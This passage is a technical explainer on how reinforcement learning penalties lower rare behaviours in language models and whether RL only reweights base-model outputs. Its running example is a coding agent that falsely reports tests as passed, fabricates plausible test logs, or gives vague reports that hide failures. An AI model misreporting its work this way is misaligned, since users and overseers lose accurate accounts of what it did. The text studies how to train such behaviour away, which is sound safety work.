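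Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived both halves of this pattern exactly for a small learning problem with two actions, one of which earns a reward. If J is the probability of the rewarded action and no other task interferes, J grows at a speed proportional to

J² × (1 − J)²

When J is close to zero, the first factor keeps growth slow. When J is close to one, 1 − J is the rate of the unwanted action, and the second factor gives the same p² as the model above.

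Schaul and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, which trains on examples of the right action instead of on the learner's own attempts. In the supervised case, their formulas contain J instead of J², so the slow start disappears. The factor (1 − J)² remains, so training the agent to copy honest reports doesn't avoid the slow finish. An agent that is already honest 99.99% of the time has little to learn from another honest example.

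*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the model gives a token a probability of 1 − ε, rewarding that token once raises its probability by an amount proportional to ε². For an honest report with a probability of 99.99%, ε² is one in 100 million. In the two-outcome model, penalising one false report lowers the rate of false reports as much as rewarding 9,999 honest reports with an advantage of the same size. In practice, the honest reports get a much smaller advantage, because their rewards are almost equal to the baseline.

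### A proved limit on the speed

The slow finish does not depend on bad luck in sampling. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that it occurs even when every update uses the exact gradient, the average over everything the model could have done. After t updates, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at least

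Δ² ÷ (6t)

where Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and the next best. If an honest report earns 1 and a false one 0, then Δ is 1 and the shortfall is simply the rate of false reports, so p is at least 1/(6t). Mei and colleagues also proved an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so this is how fast such training really converges, apart from constant factors.

The theorem applies to a choice among a fixed set of actions, each with its own logit, when rewards are between 0 and 1, the learning rate is at most 1 and t is large enough. A second theorem extends the result to tasks with many states and steps, with a smaller constant. Neither covers a neural network whose outputs share parameters, so they do not imply that a language model trained for 1,000 steps must misbehave at least once in 6,000 episodes. The reason for the slowdown does carry over, since the gradient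 still shrinks as the behaviour becomes rarer.

A larger learning rate changes the constant but not the pattern. Liu, Li and Wei (2024), in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a lower bound proportional to 1/t for any constant step size. They also found two ways to avoid this bound. One is to increase the step size as the gradient shrinks, which for a behaviour at 1 in 10,000 means steps about 10,000 times as large. The other is natural policy gradient, which adds the advantage to the logit without first multiplying it by the action's probability. In their two-action example, each natural policy gradient update divides a small rate by nearly the same factor, however small the rate is.

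Both remedies rely on exact gradients. With sampled episodes, if a batch contains no false report, a larger step only amplifies the effect of everything else in the batch. When a batch does contain one, a weight of 10,000 could seriously damage the rest of the model.

Mei and colleagues examined another way to speed up training, an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping the output distribution spread out. With the bonus, training converges exponentially fast, but to a policy that still sometimes gives false reports. If τ is the weight of the bonus and the reward gap is 1, the final odds of a false report in the two-outcome model are e^(−1/τ), which is about 1 in 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and 1 in 148 for τ = 0.2.

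### What determines the size of s

The value s = 0.1 is an assumption. In the two-outcome model, s is twice the learning rate times the size of the advantage. In a language model, it also depends on the batch, the episode length, the optimiser and how similar the false reports are to one another.

Training software usually averages the update over all episodes in a batch, so each sample has less effect in a larger batch. Doubling the episodes per step doubles the number of penalised samples but halves the effect of each, so the rate falls no faster unless the developer also raises the learning rate. The larger batch does make progress steadier. Extra steps, by contrast, lower the rate as the formula describes.

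A penalty also affects some tokens in an episode more than others. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) proves that a token's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. Once the agent has written "All tests", the word "passed" may be nearly certain, and penalising it then does almost nothing. Most of the effect comes from the few unlikely tokens at which the agent turned towards a false report. This helps in removing rare behaviour, because the gradient on such a token is close to its maximum whether the token's probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, which supports treating s as constant.

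In an agent's episode, though, the deciding token may be one among tens of thousands. The original GRPO divides each token's weight by the length of the episode, so a deciding token in an episode of 20,000 tokens has one fortieth of the weight it would have in an episode of 500. Yang and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all tokens sampled for the same prompt, as most later work does.

"Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs" reports that unlikely tokens dominate updates and disturb the likely ones. Its main proposal is to multiply each token's advantage by α × π + 1 − α, where π is the token's probability. With α = 0.3, a near-certain token keeps almost all its weight and a very rare one loses almost 30%. This and a related method improved GRPO's results on logic puzzles by up to 46.2%, but the weighting would also weaken the penalty on the rare tokens that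 start a false report, making that behaviour harder to remove.

The most direct way to find s is to measure it early, while cases are still plentiful. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.5% over 14 penalised samples, s is ln 2 ÷ 14, or about 0.05, and later reductions will take twice as many episodes as in the tables above. The developer should compare measured rates and not just the probabilities of the particular false reports in the batch, which will probably fall further than the probabilities of false reports worded differently.

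### Groups, clipping and the KL penalty

GRPO makes the penalty stronger when the behaviour is less common, but only up to a point. If one episode in a group of G is bad, and the others all earn the same higher reward, the bad one's advantage is

−√(G − 1)

A false report that is the only one in its group gets an advantage of −2.65 in a group of 8, −3.87 in a group of 16 and −7.94 in a group of 64. When the rate p is well above 1/G, where G is the group size, the typical group contains several false reports, and each gets a smaller penalty. The penalty grows as the rate falls, so the rate falls faster than the 1/p formula predicts. Once p is far below 1/G, nearly every group that contains a false report contains exactly one, so the penalty stops growing and the 1/p formula applies again with a larger s. If the total number of episodes per step stays the same, moving from groups of 8 to groups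 of 64 triples s, which divides every episode count by three but leaves the pattern unchanged.

Other differences in reward weaken this effect. Suppose four of eight episodes produce working code and earn 1. Three fail and admit it, earning 0, and one fails and claims success, earning −1. The false report's advantage is then −1.98 instead of −2.65, and each honest failure's is −0.54. The agent's incentive to admit a failure rather than claim success is the difference between these two advantages, which is only 1.44.

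Clipping limits how far a single batch can lower a token's probability. GRPO takes this feature from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It compares each token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. If a token has a negative advantage and its probability has already fallen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, it contributes nothing more to the update. Clipping has no effect at the first update on a batch, when the two probabilities are still equal, but it matters when the developer goes over the same batch several times. If one token decides whether the report is false, the false report's log probability can then fall by only about 0.22 per batch, and a tenfold reduction takes at least ten batches that contain a case. Clipping is not a strict limit, since a single large step can overshoot it. It also applies to each token separately, so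 a false report that depends on five unlikely tokens can fall to about a third of its former probability in one batch.

A KL penalty limits how far the rate can fall, no matter how long training lasts. Let c be the reward that the agent loses for a false report and β the weight of the KL penalty. The reward pushes the log-odds down with a strength proportional to c. The KL penalty pulls it back with a strength proportional to β times the distance from the reference model's log-odds. The two forces balance when the log-odds has fallen by c/β, so

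optimal odds = reference odds × e^(−c/β)

With c = 1, the lowest rates are:

| Reference model's rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 730 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 220 million | 1 in 74,000 |

If the reference rate is 1%, β is 0.1 and s is 0.1, the agent would need about 22 million episodes to get near the floor, so the floor hardly matters and the main obstacle is a shortage of samples. With β = 0.5, the agent comes close to the floor within tens of thousands of episodes, and more training after that barely lowers the rate. Raising the penalty c fivefold has the same effect on the floor as dividing β by five.

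This formula applies when the KL penalty is part of the reward or when training follows its exact gradient. GRPO usually adds an estimate of it to the loss instead, which can set a much higher floor. In the gradient that Yang and colleagues derive, the weight of a freshly sampled token is

advantage + β × (reference probability ÷ current probability − 1)

If a false report depends on one token and is the only one in a group of 8, then with β = 0.1 the two parts cancel once the token's probability has fallen to 1/27.5 of its reference value. With a reference rate of 1%, the rate stops falling at about 1 in 2,750, instead of 1 in 2.2 million. A heavier penalty doesn't lower this floor, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantage stays at −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 5. Reducing β to 0.001 lowers the floor to about 1 in 265,000.

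Developers may not face this floor when they train for mathematical reasoning. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that recent work often sets the KL weight close to zero or drops the penalty altogether. Developers who train for general conduct have more reason to keep the penalty, and if they do, they should check which form of it their software uses.

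### Where the removed probability goes

When a penalised token loses probability, the other tokens gain the same amount in total. Zhu and colleagues derived how the logits change: apart from a common factor, the penalised token's logit falls in proportion to 1 − π, where π is its probability, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's own probability. The logits of the most likely alternatives therefore rise the most.

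Suppose the agent has four ways of ending an episode: a full honest report, a brief honest one and two differently worded false ones. The table shows what happens when training penalises the first false wording once, with a learning rate times advantage of 0.1:

| Ending | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full honest report | 90% | 90.7% | +0.8% |
| Brief honest report | 9.98% | 9.28% | −7.0% |
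| False report, first wording (penalised) | 0.0100% | 0.0083% | −16.7% |
| False report, second wording | 0.0100% | 0.0092% | −7.9% |

The second false wording also becomes rarer, but only because the full honest report has become more likely relative to every other ending. The brief honest report becomes rarer by almost as much, so the ratio between these two unsampled endings changes by only 1%. In a real model, the penalty would affect them differently only if the model's parameters already connected the two false wordings, so that penalising one also made the other less likely.

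The example also shows that a penalty can make a model's answers less varied. The penalised wording lost less than 0.002 percentage points of probability, yet the full honest report gained 0.7 points, nearly all of it from the brief one. Zhu and colleagues present penalties as a way to preserve variety, which is plausible when the wrong answer is common and several alternatives are about equally likely. RRV and colleagues analyse that situation and find that the removed probability goes mostly to the other likely continuations. When the penalised token is very rare and one alternative is far more likely than the rest, the same rule makes that alternative more dominant.

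Probability can also move to an ending that is only slightly better than the penalised one. Mei and colleagues simulated three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting with a 94% probability on the worst. When the best action started at 5% and the second best at 1%, training came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When those two starting probabilities were swapped, training first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. An agent might replace false reports with vague ones that leave out the failed tests, if the grader penalises those only slightly. The measured rate of false reports would then fall quickly, but the user would be just as badly informed.

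Penalising wrong answers can greatly improve a model's accuracy even without rewarding right ones. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, on 7,500 problems, penalising only its wrong answers. Its accuracy on a single attempt at the test problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.3% that GRPO reached using both right and wrong answers. Training on right answers alone gave 74.1%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved 96.9%, the same as before training, while the one trained on right answers dropped to 91.2%.

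The untrained model in that experiment failed more than a third of the time, so there were plenty of wrong answers to penalise. Zhu and colleagues consider it an advantage that updates stop once the model consistently avoids a mistake, since this protects against overfitting. But it also makes it hard to train a behaviour down to an extremely low rate.

The choice of negative examples seems to matter as well. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one set of additional weights for the model Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on incorrect ones. For each question, they picked the option whose log-likelihood with the first set of weights most exceeded its log-likelihood with the second. Accuracy was 60% without training, 66% with the correct answers alone and 81% with both. Increasing the number of incorrect examples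 from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points. Plausible wrong answers helped most, although even text from an unrelated test raised accuracy to 70%. Training on correct answers alone did little to lower the likelihood of plausible wrong ones.

This is only indirect evidence about penalties, because Hamdan and Yuret trained a second version of the model to imitate wrong answers and subtracted its scores. That method works for multiple-choice questions but is hard to apply to writing text. Their results suggest that a developer should penalise false reports that could pass for honest ones, rather than expect rewards for honest reports to eliminate those false reports.

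### An experiment with two-token outputs

In most experiments researchers can only estimate the rate of a rare behaviour, but Zhao and colleagues made the problem small enough to calculate the rate exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and let it write at most two tokens. The reward came from a classifier that scores how inoffensive a text is. They counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a list of mostly swear words, and added up the probabilities of all such outputs. This takes about 50,000 calculations, one for each possible first token.

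Zhao and colleagues tried two standard methods, PPO and a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. Both cut the probability of a bad output quickly at first, then barely reduced it further. RePULSe, a method that seeks out bad outputs and penalises them, kept lowering the probability throughout training and reached a far lower level. It made half as many updates to the model as the other methods, because it used half of its samples to find bad outputs.

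The main comparison used no KL penalty, so a KL floor can't explain why the standard methods stalled. The shape of their curves fits the 1/p formula, under which progress never stops but soon becomes too slow to see on a graph. The experiment doesn't rule out other causes. For example, the classifier may score some words on the list almost the same as harmless words, which would leave little to penalise.

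All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, so a developer who watched only the reward during training could not have distinguished a model that had nearly stopped improving on bad outputs from one that was still improving. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, removing every remaining false report raises the average reward by a ten-thousandth of the penalty, far less than the usual variation between batches.

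### Where real networks depart from the model

In the two-outcome model, the log-odds of a false report change only when training penalises one. In a neural network, other updates can change them too, because every update changes parameters that the false report also depends on. Yang and colleagues measured this kind of side effect while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles. Updating the model only on tokens with probabilities below 25% changed the probabilities of tokens above 75% more than updating on those likely tokens directly. After an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens with probabilities above 75% became more likely, although the reward should have raised all their probabilities.

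Side effects matter more as the behaviour becomes rarer, because more updates happen between penalised samples. Schaul and colleagues give formulas for a learner with two tasks that share one parameter, where progress on either task moves the parameter the wrong way for the other. Suppose the first task is honest reporting, and the learner currently succeeds at the second task half the time. By these formulas, once the rate of false reports is below about 15%, the second task pulls on the parameter more strongly than the training against false reports does, and false reports become more common until the learner has nearly mastered the second task. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the second task's pull is 1,250 times as strong.

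Schaul and colleagues deliberately built this conflict into their example, and it disappeared when they gave each task its own network. Real tasks may conflict less, or help each other. For example, learning to write accurate summaries could make false test reports rarer even if no false report is penalised. The direction and size of the effect have to be measured.

Even a weak conflict with the rest of the training can keep the rate from falling below a certain level. Suppose the rest of the training raises the log-odds of a false report by only 0.001 per step. With 2,048 episodes per step and s = 0.1, penalised samples lower the log-odds by 204.8 × p per step on average. The two effects balance at a rate of about 1 in 205,000, and further training of the same kind leaves the rate there. The developer can lower this level by reducing the upward drift, by giving each penalised sample a larger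 effect, or by finding more false reports to penalise per step.

Differences between prompts cause another departure. If a penalty on one prompt hardly affects the others, training first fixes the prompts on which false reports are common, since those supply most of the penalised samples. The remaining false reports are then spread over many prompts, each of which rarely produces one. The measured value of s falls as this happens, so a developer who estimated it early in training will overestimate later progress.

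## Does reinforcement learning only reweight what the base model already does?

The coding agent's rate of false test reports falls quickly at first and then very slowly, because there are fewer and fewer false reports to penalise. Whether more training could remove the behaviour completely is part of a wider debate about what reinforcement learning does to a language model. Several research groups argue that it mostly changes how often a model does things it could already do, and adds or removes very little. If so, a penalised behaviour might stay in the model at a low probability, and later training could bring it back. But almost all the evidence is about correct answers that training rewards, mostly in mathematics, programming and factual questions.

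### The claim and its test

In this debate, the base model is the model just before reinforcement learning. It has learned to predict text and, in some studies, also to imitate sample answers.

Average accuracy cannot show whether training has only reweighted what the base model already does. If accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may solve the same problems more reliably. Researchers therefore give the base and trained models many attempts at each problem and compare pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

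Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt on 80 out of 100 questions and a 1% chance on the other 20. Training raises the 10% to 60% but lowers the 1% to zero. The two models then compare as follows:

| Attempts per question | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 48.0% |
| 8 | 47.1% | 79.9% |
| 256 | 98.5% | 80.0% |

With one attempt per question, the trained model solves nearly six times as many questions as the base model. With 27 or more attempts, the base model solves more. If training had taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, the trained model would stay ahead even with many attempts.

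### Base models catch up in mathematics and programming

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and most later studies respond to this comparison. They used six sets of mathematics problems, three of programming tasks and two of problems with images. For mathematics, they took Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and compared each pretrained model with a version trained from it by GRPO without an imitation stage first.

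The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given a single attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. One trained model fell behind as the number of attempts grew, despite starting nearly 30 points ahead. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

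With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. There were 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. The same was true for five out of six problems from the much harder AIME 2024 competition, leaving out one unclear case. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a guessed program almost never passes a full set of tests.

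They also examined whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. Their measure was perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the base model's own solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model. The evidence is weak because it comes from 16 solutions per model to each of just two AIME problems. Perplexity also barely changes when a solution contains a single unlikely token. Replacing one near-certain token in a 1,000-token solution with one that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes the solution 10,000 times less likely, but raises its perplexity by only 0.9%. A solution can therefore have typical perplexity even if it depends on a step that the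 base model almost never takes.

The crossover itself is better supported. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 solutions per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k only slightly. A small KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to the base model, but adding one left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Training a small model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did raise its whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

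### Counting the questions gained and lost

A model's average score can stay the same while it starts solving some questions and stops solving others. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) therefore compares models question by question. It distinguishes exact support, which a model with a softmax never loses, from observed support, the questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. A question can drop out of observed support while its correct answers keep a small probability.

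Strictly speaking, reinforcement learning can only reweight the base model's outputs, because the base model already had some chance of writing anything the trained model writes. The claim is testable only if it specifies a number, for example that the base model can find the answer within 8,000 attempts.

Wu and colleagues allowed 8,192 attempts per mathematics question for most models, 4,096 for those with 14 billion parameters, and usually 1,024 or 2,048 on other tasks. Their main examples were two versions of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning. Out of 3,404 questions, ProRL-1.5B-v2 and its base model both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. Training gained 48 questions and lost 175. In mathematics alone it gained 9 and lost 62. The totals for all eight models were:

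| Trained model | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 attempts) | 83 | 104 |
| OVR-7B (problems with images) | 3 | 4 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but in the last three the difference could be chance. Even if training changed nothing, a question that is very rarely answered correctly would sometimes be solved by only one model, and it would be as likely to count as a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 23 would then occur about a third of the time, while one as uneven as 48 to 175 would almost never occur.

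Lucky guesses may still inflate the losses. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so 8,192 random guesses would include about eight correct ones. A base model is more likely than its trained version to benefit from luck because its final answers vary more. Across five mathematics tests, the average entropy of the final answers, which measures how spread out they are, was 1.30 for ProRL's base model and 0.66 for ProRL.

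The sampling settings matter too. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which means the model draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that makes up at least 95% of the probability. Software usually applies the temperature first. When only two tokens are plausible, it then never draws the less likely one if that token's probability at temperature 1 is below about 15%. Training that lowers the token from 20% to 10% could therefore make a solution disappear from these tests even though the model would still often produce it at temperature 1. This is probably not the whole explanation, because when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

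Ideal reweighting would not lose any questions. Wu and colleagues analyse an update that multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones rises by a factor f, the chance of a correct answer changes from s to

f × s ÷ (1 − s + f × s)

With f = 100, a chance of 0.1% becomes 9.1%. The chance never falls when f is above 1, so pass@k cannot fall either. The losses must therefore come from something else in real training. One likely cause is that training rewards only the correct solutions it samples, which lowers the probability of all other outputs, including correct solutions it did not sample. Another is that when nearly all attempts at a question fail, the question rarely produces an update of its own, so most changes to its answers are side effects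 of training on other questions.

The number of problems a model loses can also grow as training continues. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. By step 30, the model had gained 13 olympiad problems that its base model didn't solve and lost 22 that its base model did. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. On two other tests, it was ahead of its base model partway through training but behind at the end.

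### How training finds answers that 128 samples missed

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested memory rather than reasoning. They had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer factual questions without written reasoning, and rewarded correct answers. They removed every test question that asked for a fact covered in training, so the models could not score better by learning the answers. On average, accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms. For Llama 3.1 on the Natural Questions test, it rose from 30.2% to 46.4%.

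The trained models seem to have reweighted what the base models already did. With one or two attempts, they did as well as the base models did with 16 or 32, and the gap between the two was much smaller at 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without a top-p limit, so their result does not depend on cutting off unlikely tokens.

They then looked for the training questions that caused the improvement. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each question and sorted the questions by how many were correct. They trained separate models on three of the groups, using the same number of questions from each:

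| Correct answers in 128 samples | Share of the full improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data but were the most useful group. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the improvements from training on each group largely overlap. Training on the first two groups together recovered the full improvement.

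A model may still be able to learn by reinforcement from a question it got wrong in all 128 samples, because its chance of answering correctly may be small rather than zero. The 95% upper bound on that chance is about 2.3%. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly would fail all 128 times with probability 28%. The training then sampled five answers to each question in each of eight passes through the data, for 40 more attempts. At a 1% chance, the probability that at least one of these is correct is 33%.

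Rarer correct answers can turn up because there are many questions. Suppose there are 1,800 questions, and each sampled answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. With five answers per question, a single pass samples 9,000 answers, and about nine will be correct. In a group of five, one correct answer gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Training makes the correct answer more likely, so it turns up more often in later passes and earns more reward. The average reward on these questions started close to zero and rose steadily, in line with the slow start and later acceleration of any rare behaviour that training rewards.

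Forty attempts are still too few to produce a correct answer to every question, so some of the improvement must have spread from one question to another. The test results support this. On test questions with no correct answer in 128 samples before training, the trained models gave the correct answer as their first choice 6% to 13% of the time, although training had never rewarded that answer.

The method hardly changed accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of questions that the base models answered correctly at most 5.4% of the time. The grader also made a large difference. When Yang and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a rule that accepted only the exact expected wording, Llama's improvement on Natural Questions shrank from 16 percentage points to 2.

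### Evidence that training can go further

The strongest evidence against the reweighting view comes from models whose entire training history is known. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models (100 million parameters) on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

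On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as the reweighting view predicts. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not have this effect.

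In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the stories, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve problems in the new setting when they made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, when simple two-operation problems in that setting made up 1%.

Both results make sense if training reweights individual steps and the model combines them. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the long problem 36% of the time. The complete solution was practically absent from the base model even though every step was common. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation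 for some of the puzzles that the model learned to solve with ProRL.

Tool-using agents also have to combine steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Within 64 attempts, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model 77. The trained agent solved five that the base model did not, and missed one that the base model solved. On a single attempt, the trained agent scored 33.5% and the base model 36.3%, so the trained agent led only when given more attempts, which is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics.

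Five gains and one loss are too few to rely on, since six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. Questions that took two independent searches also split five to one, and pooling the two kinds of question lowers that probability to 4%. Zhai and colleagues describe the gained questions as beyond the base model at any number of attempts, but 64 failed attempts at a question only show that the model's chance of success was below about 4.6%. They themselves attribute the improvement to reweighting. The trained agent favoured search plans that more often led to a correct answer, and made somewhat better use of what it found.

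Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report much larger gains. They began each of three rounds by sampling 256 answers per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved. They then trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these, and afterwards applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, average pass@256 on mathematics rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the trained model solved 226. In 38 other cases, the base model had solved the problem but the trained model did not.

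This does not show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because the imitated solutions may have supplied the new ability. The base models' scores may also understate their ability. One of the base models, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, solved only 15% of a standard set of problems on a single attempt, whereas an older DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 85% on the same set in tests by Wu and colleagues. The later test probably cut answers short or rejected their format, in which case some of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer properly.

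Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning much earlier than usual, to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved during its pretraining on 50 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning on the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%, and also raised pass@32. When they first trained a copy to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that imitation causes this narrowing.

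Imitation cannot be the only cause, because Yue and colleagues skipped the imitation stage in their mathematics experiments and still saw the base models overtake the trained ones. The reported results for the earliest copies also leave out training runs that failed to improve. Reinforcement learning was less effective than imitation on harder competition problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining data.

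### Why the studies reach different answers

Much of the disagreement depends on how many attempts the models are given. In one type of puzzle that Wu and colleagues tested, the model must colour a graph with 20 points so that no two connected points share a colour. ProRL solved every puzzle within 8 attempts, while the base model solved 19% within 64 attempts and 90% within 4,096. Training would therefore appear to have made 81% of the puzzles newly solvable if testing stopped at 64 attempts, but only 10% if it continued to 4,096. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts and Zhai and colleagues at 64, which is about where base models begin to overtake trained models in mathematics. Their results show that training enabled models to produce answers within a few dozen attempts, but not that the base model was unable to produce them with more.

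The choice of task explains another part of the disagreement. Pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics and code, so a base model can solve most standard problems some of the time, and training does little beyond making it more reliable. Training can add more on problems longer than any in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues saw both outcomes in the same models and argue that the two sides have mostly studied different kinds of task.

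Longer training does not seem to consistently favour either side. The DAPO run lost more questions as it continued, and ProRL's long training ended with a net loss, but ProRL kept a lead on a few puzzles at every number of attempts tested, up to 16,384. The comparison with imitation is also unsettled. Wu and colleagues trained a model on about 103,000 problems and found no net loss from imitation on any of six tests, but a net loss from DAPO on four. Zhai and colleagues used 200 problems and got the opposite result on their hardest questions, where imitation gained three and lost seven.

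The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. It can also lead the model to combine familiar steps into solutions that the base model would practically never produce, and it often makes some rare correct solutions even rarer. All the pass@k comparisons used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much larger models gain from much longer training.

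### From correct answers to unwanted behaviour

Findings about rewarded answers do not automatically apply to penalised false reports. Rewarding an answer makes the model produce it more often, which gives training more samples to reward, whereas penalising false reports makes them rarer and leaves fewer samples to penalise.

A rare tendency can survive unseen and grow if later training rewards it. Yang and colleagues showed this for answers that 128 samples had missed, and their method does not require the answers to be true, so the lesson carries over to false reports. Suppose the example run has lowered the agent's rate of false reports from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 215,000, and a later grader then rewards them as strongly as the first run penalised them. In the two-outcome model, a second run of the same length would undo the reduction, and about 50 more steps would make false reports common.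 A developer who has trained a behaviour down to a very low rate therefore still has to check whether any later grader rewards it.

None of these studies shows that a penalised tendency persists. They counted correct answers, and nobody tracked a particular mistake through training to check whether it remained after thousands of samples. A direct test would penalise a mistake that the base model makes at a known rate, then sample the trained model tens of thousands of times at temperature 1 without a top-p limit. Until someone runs such a test, the case for persistence rests mainly on the shortage of samples and the fact that softmax never gives a token zero probability, neither of which shows that the remaining rate is high enough to matter.

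The 175 questions that ProRL lost are evidence in the other direction. Training never penalised correct answers to these questions and would have rewarded any it sampled, yet they became too rare to find. If correct answers can become rare this way, an unwanted behaviour might too, even if training never samples it.

This kind of fading is not enough to rely on. If none of 8,192 attempts gives a correct answer, the chance of one is below about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. The agent's false reports, at 1 in 10,000, are already rarer than that, so the same number of attempts would often show none even before any penalty. Top-p sampling can also hide a behaviour that returns at other settings. The fading also removed correct answers that training was meant to encourage, and nothing in the results suggests that such side effects remove harmful behaviour more readily than useful behaviour.

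Reinforcement learning could also create unwanted behaviour that the base model practically never showed, just as it created new abilities in some studies. Suppose a convincing false report requires the agent to skip the tests, write a plausible test log and claim success. If the base model does each of these independently in 1% of episodes, it does all three in about one in a million. If the grader rewards speed, tidy logs and confident summaries, training could raise each to 30%, and all three together would appear in 2.7% of episodes. Imitating another model's solutions could introduce bad habits more directly, as it introduced new reasoning in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. A developer who finds no false reports in the base model therefore has to check again during and after training.

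## Setting temperature, group size and other exploration controls

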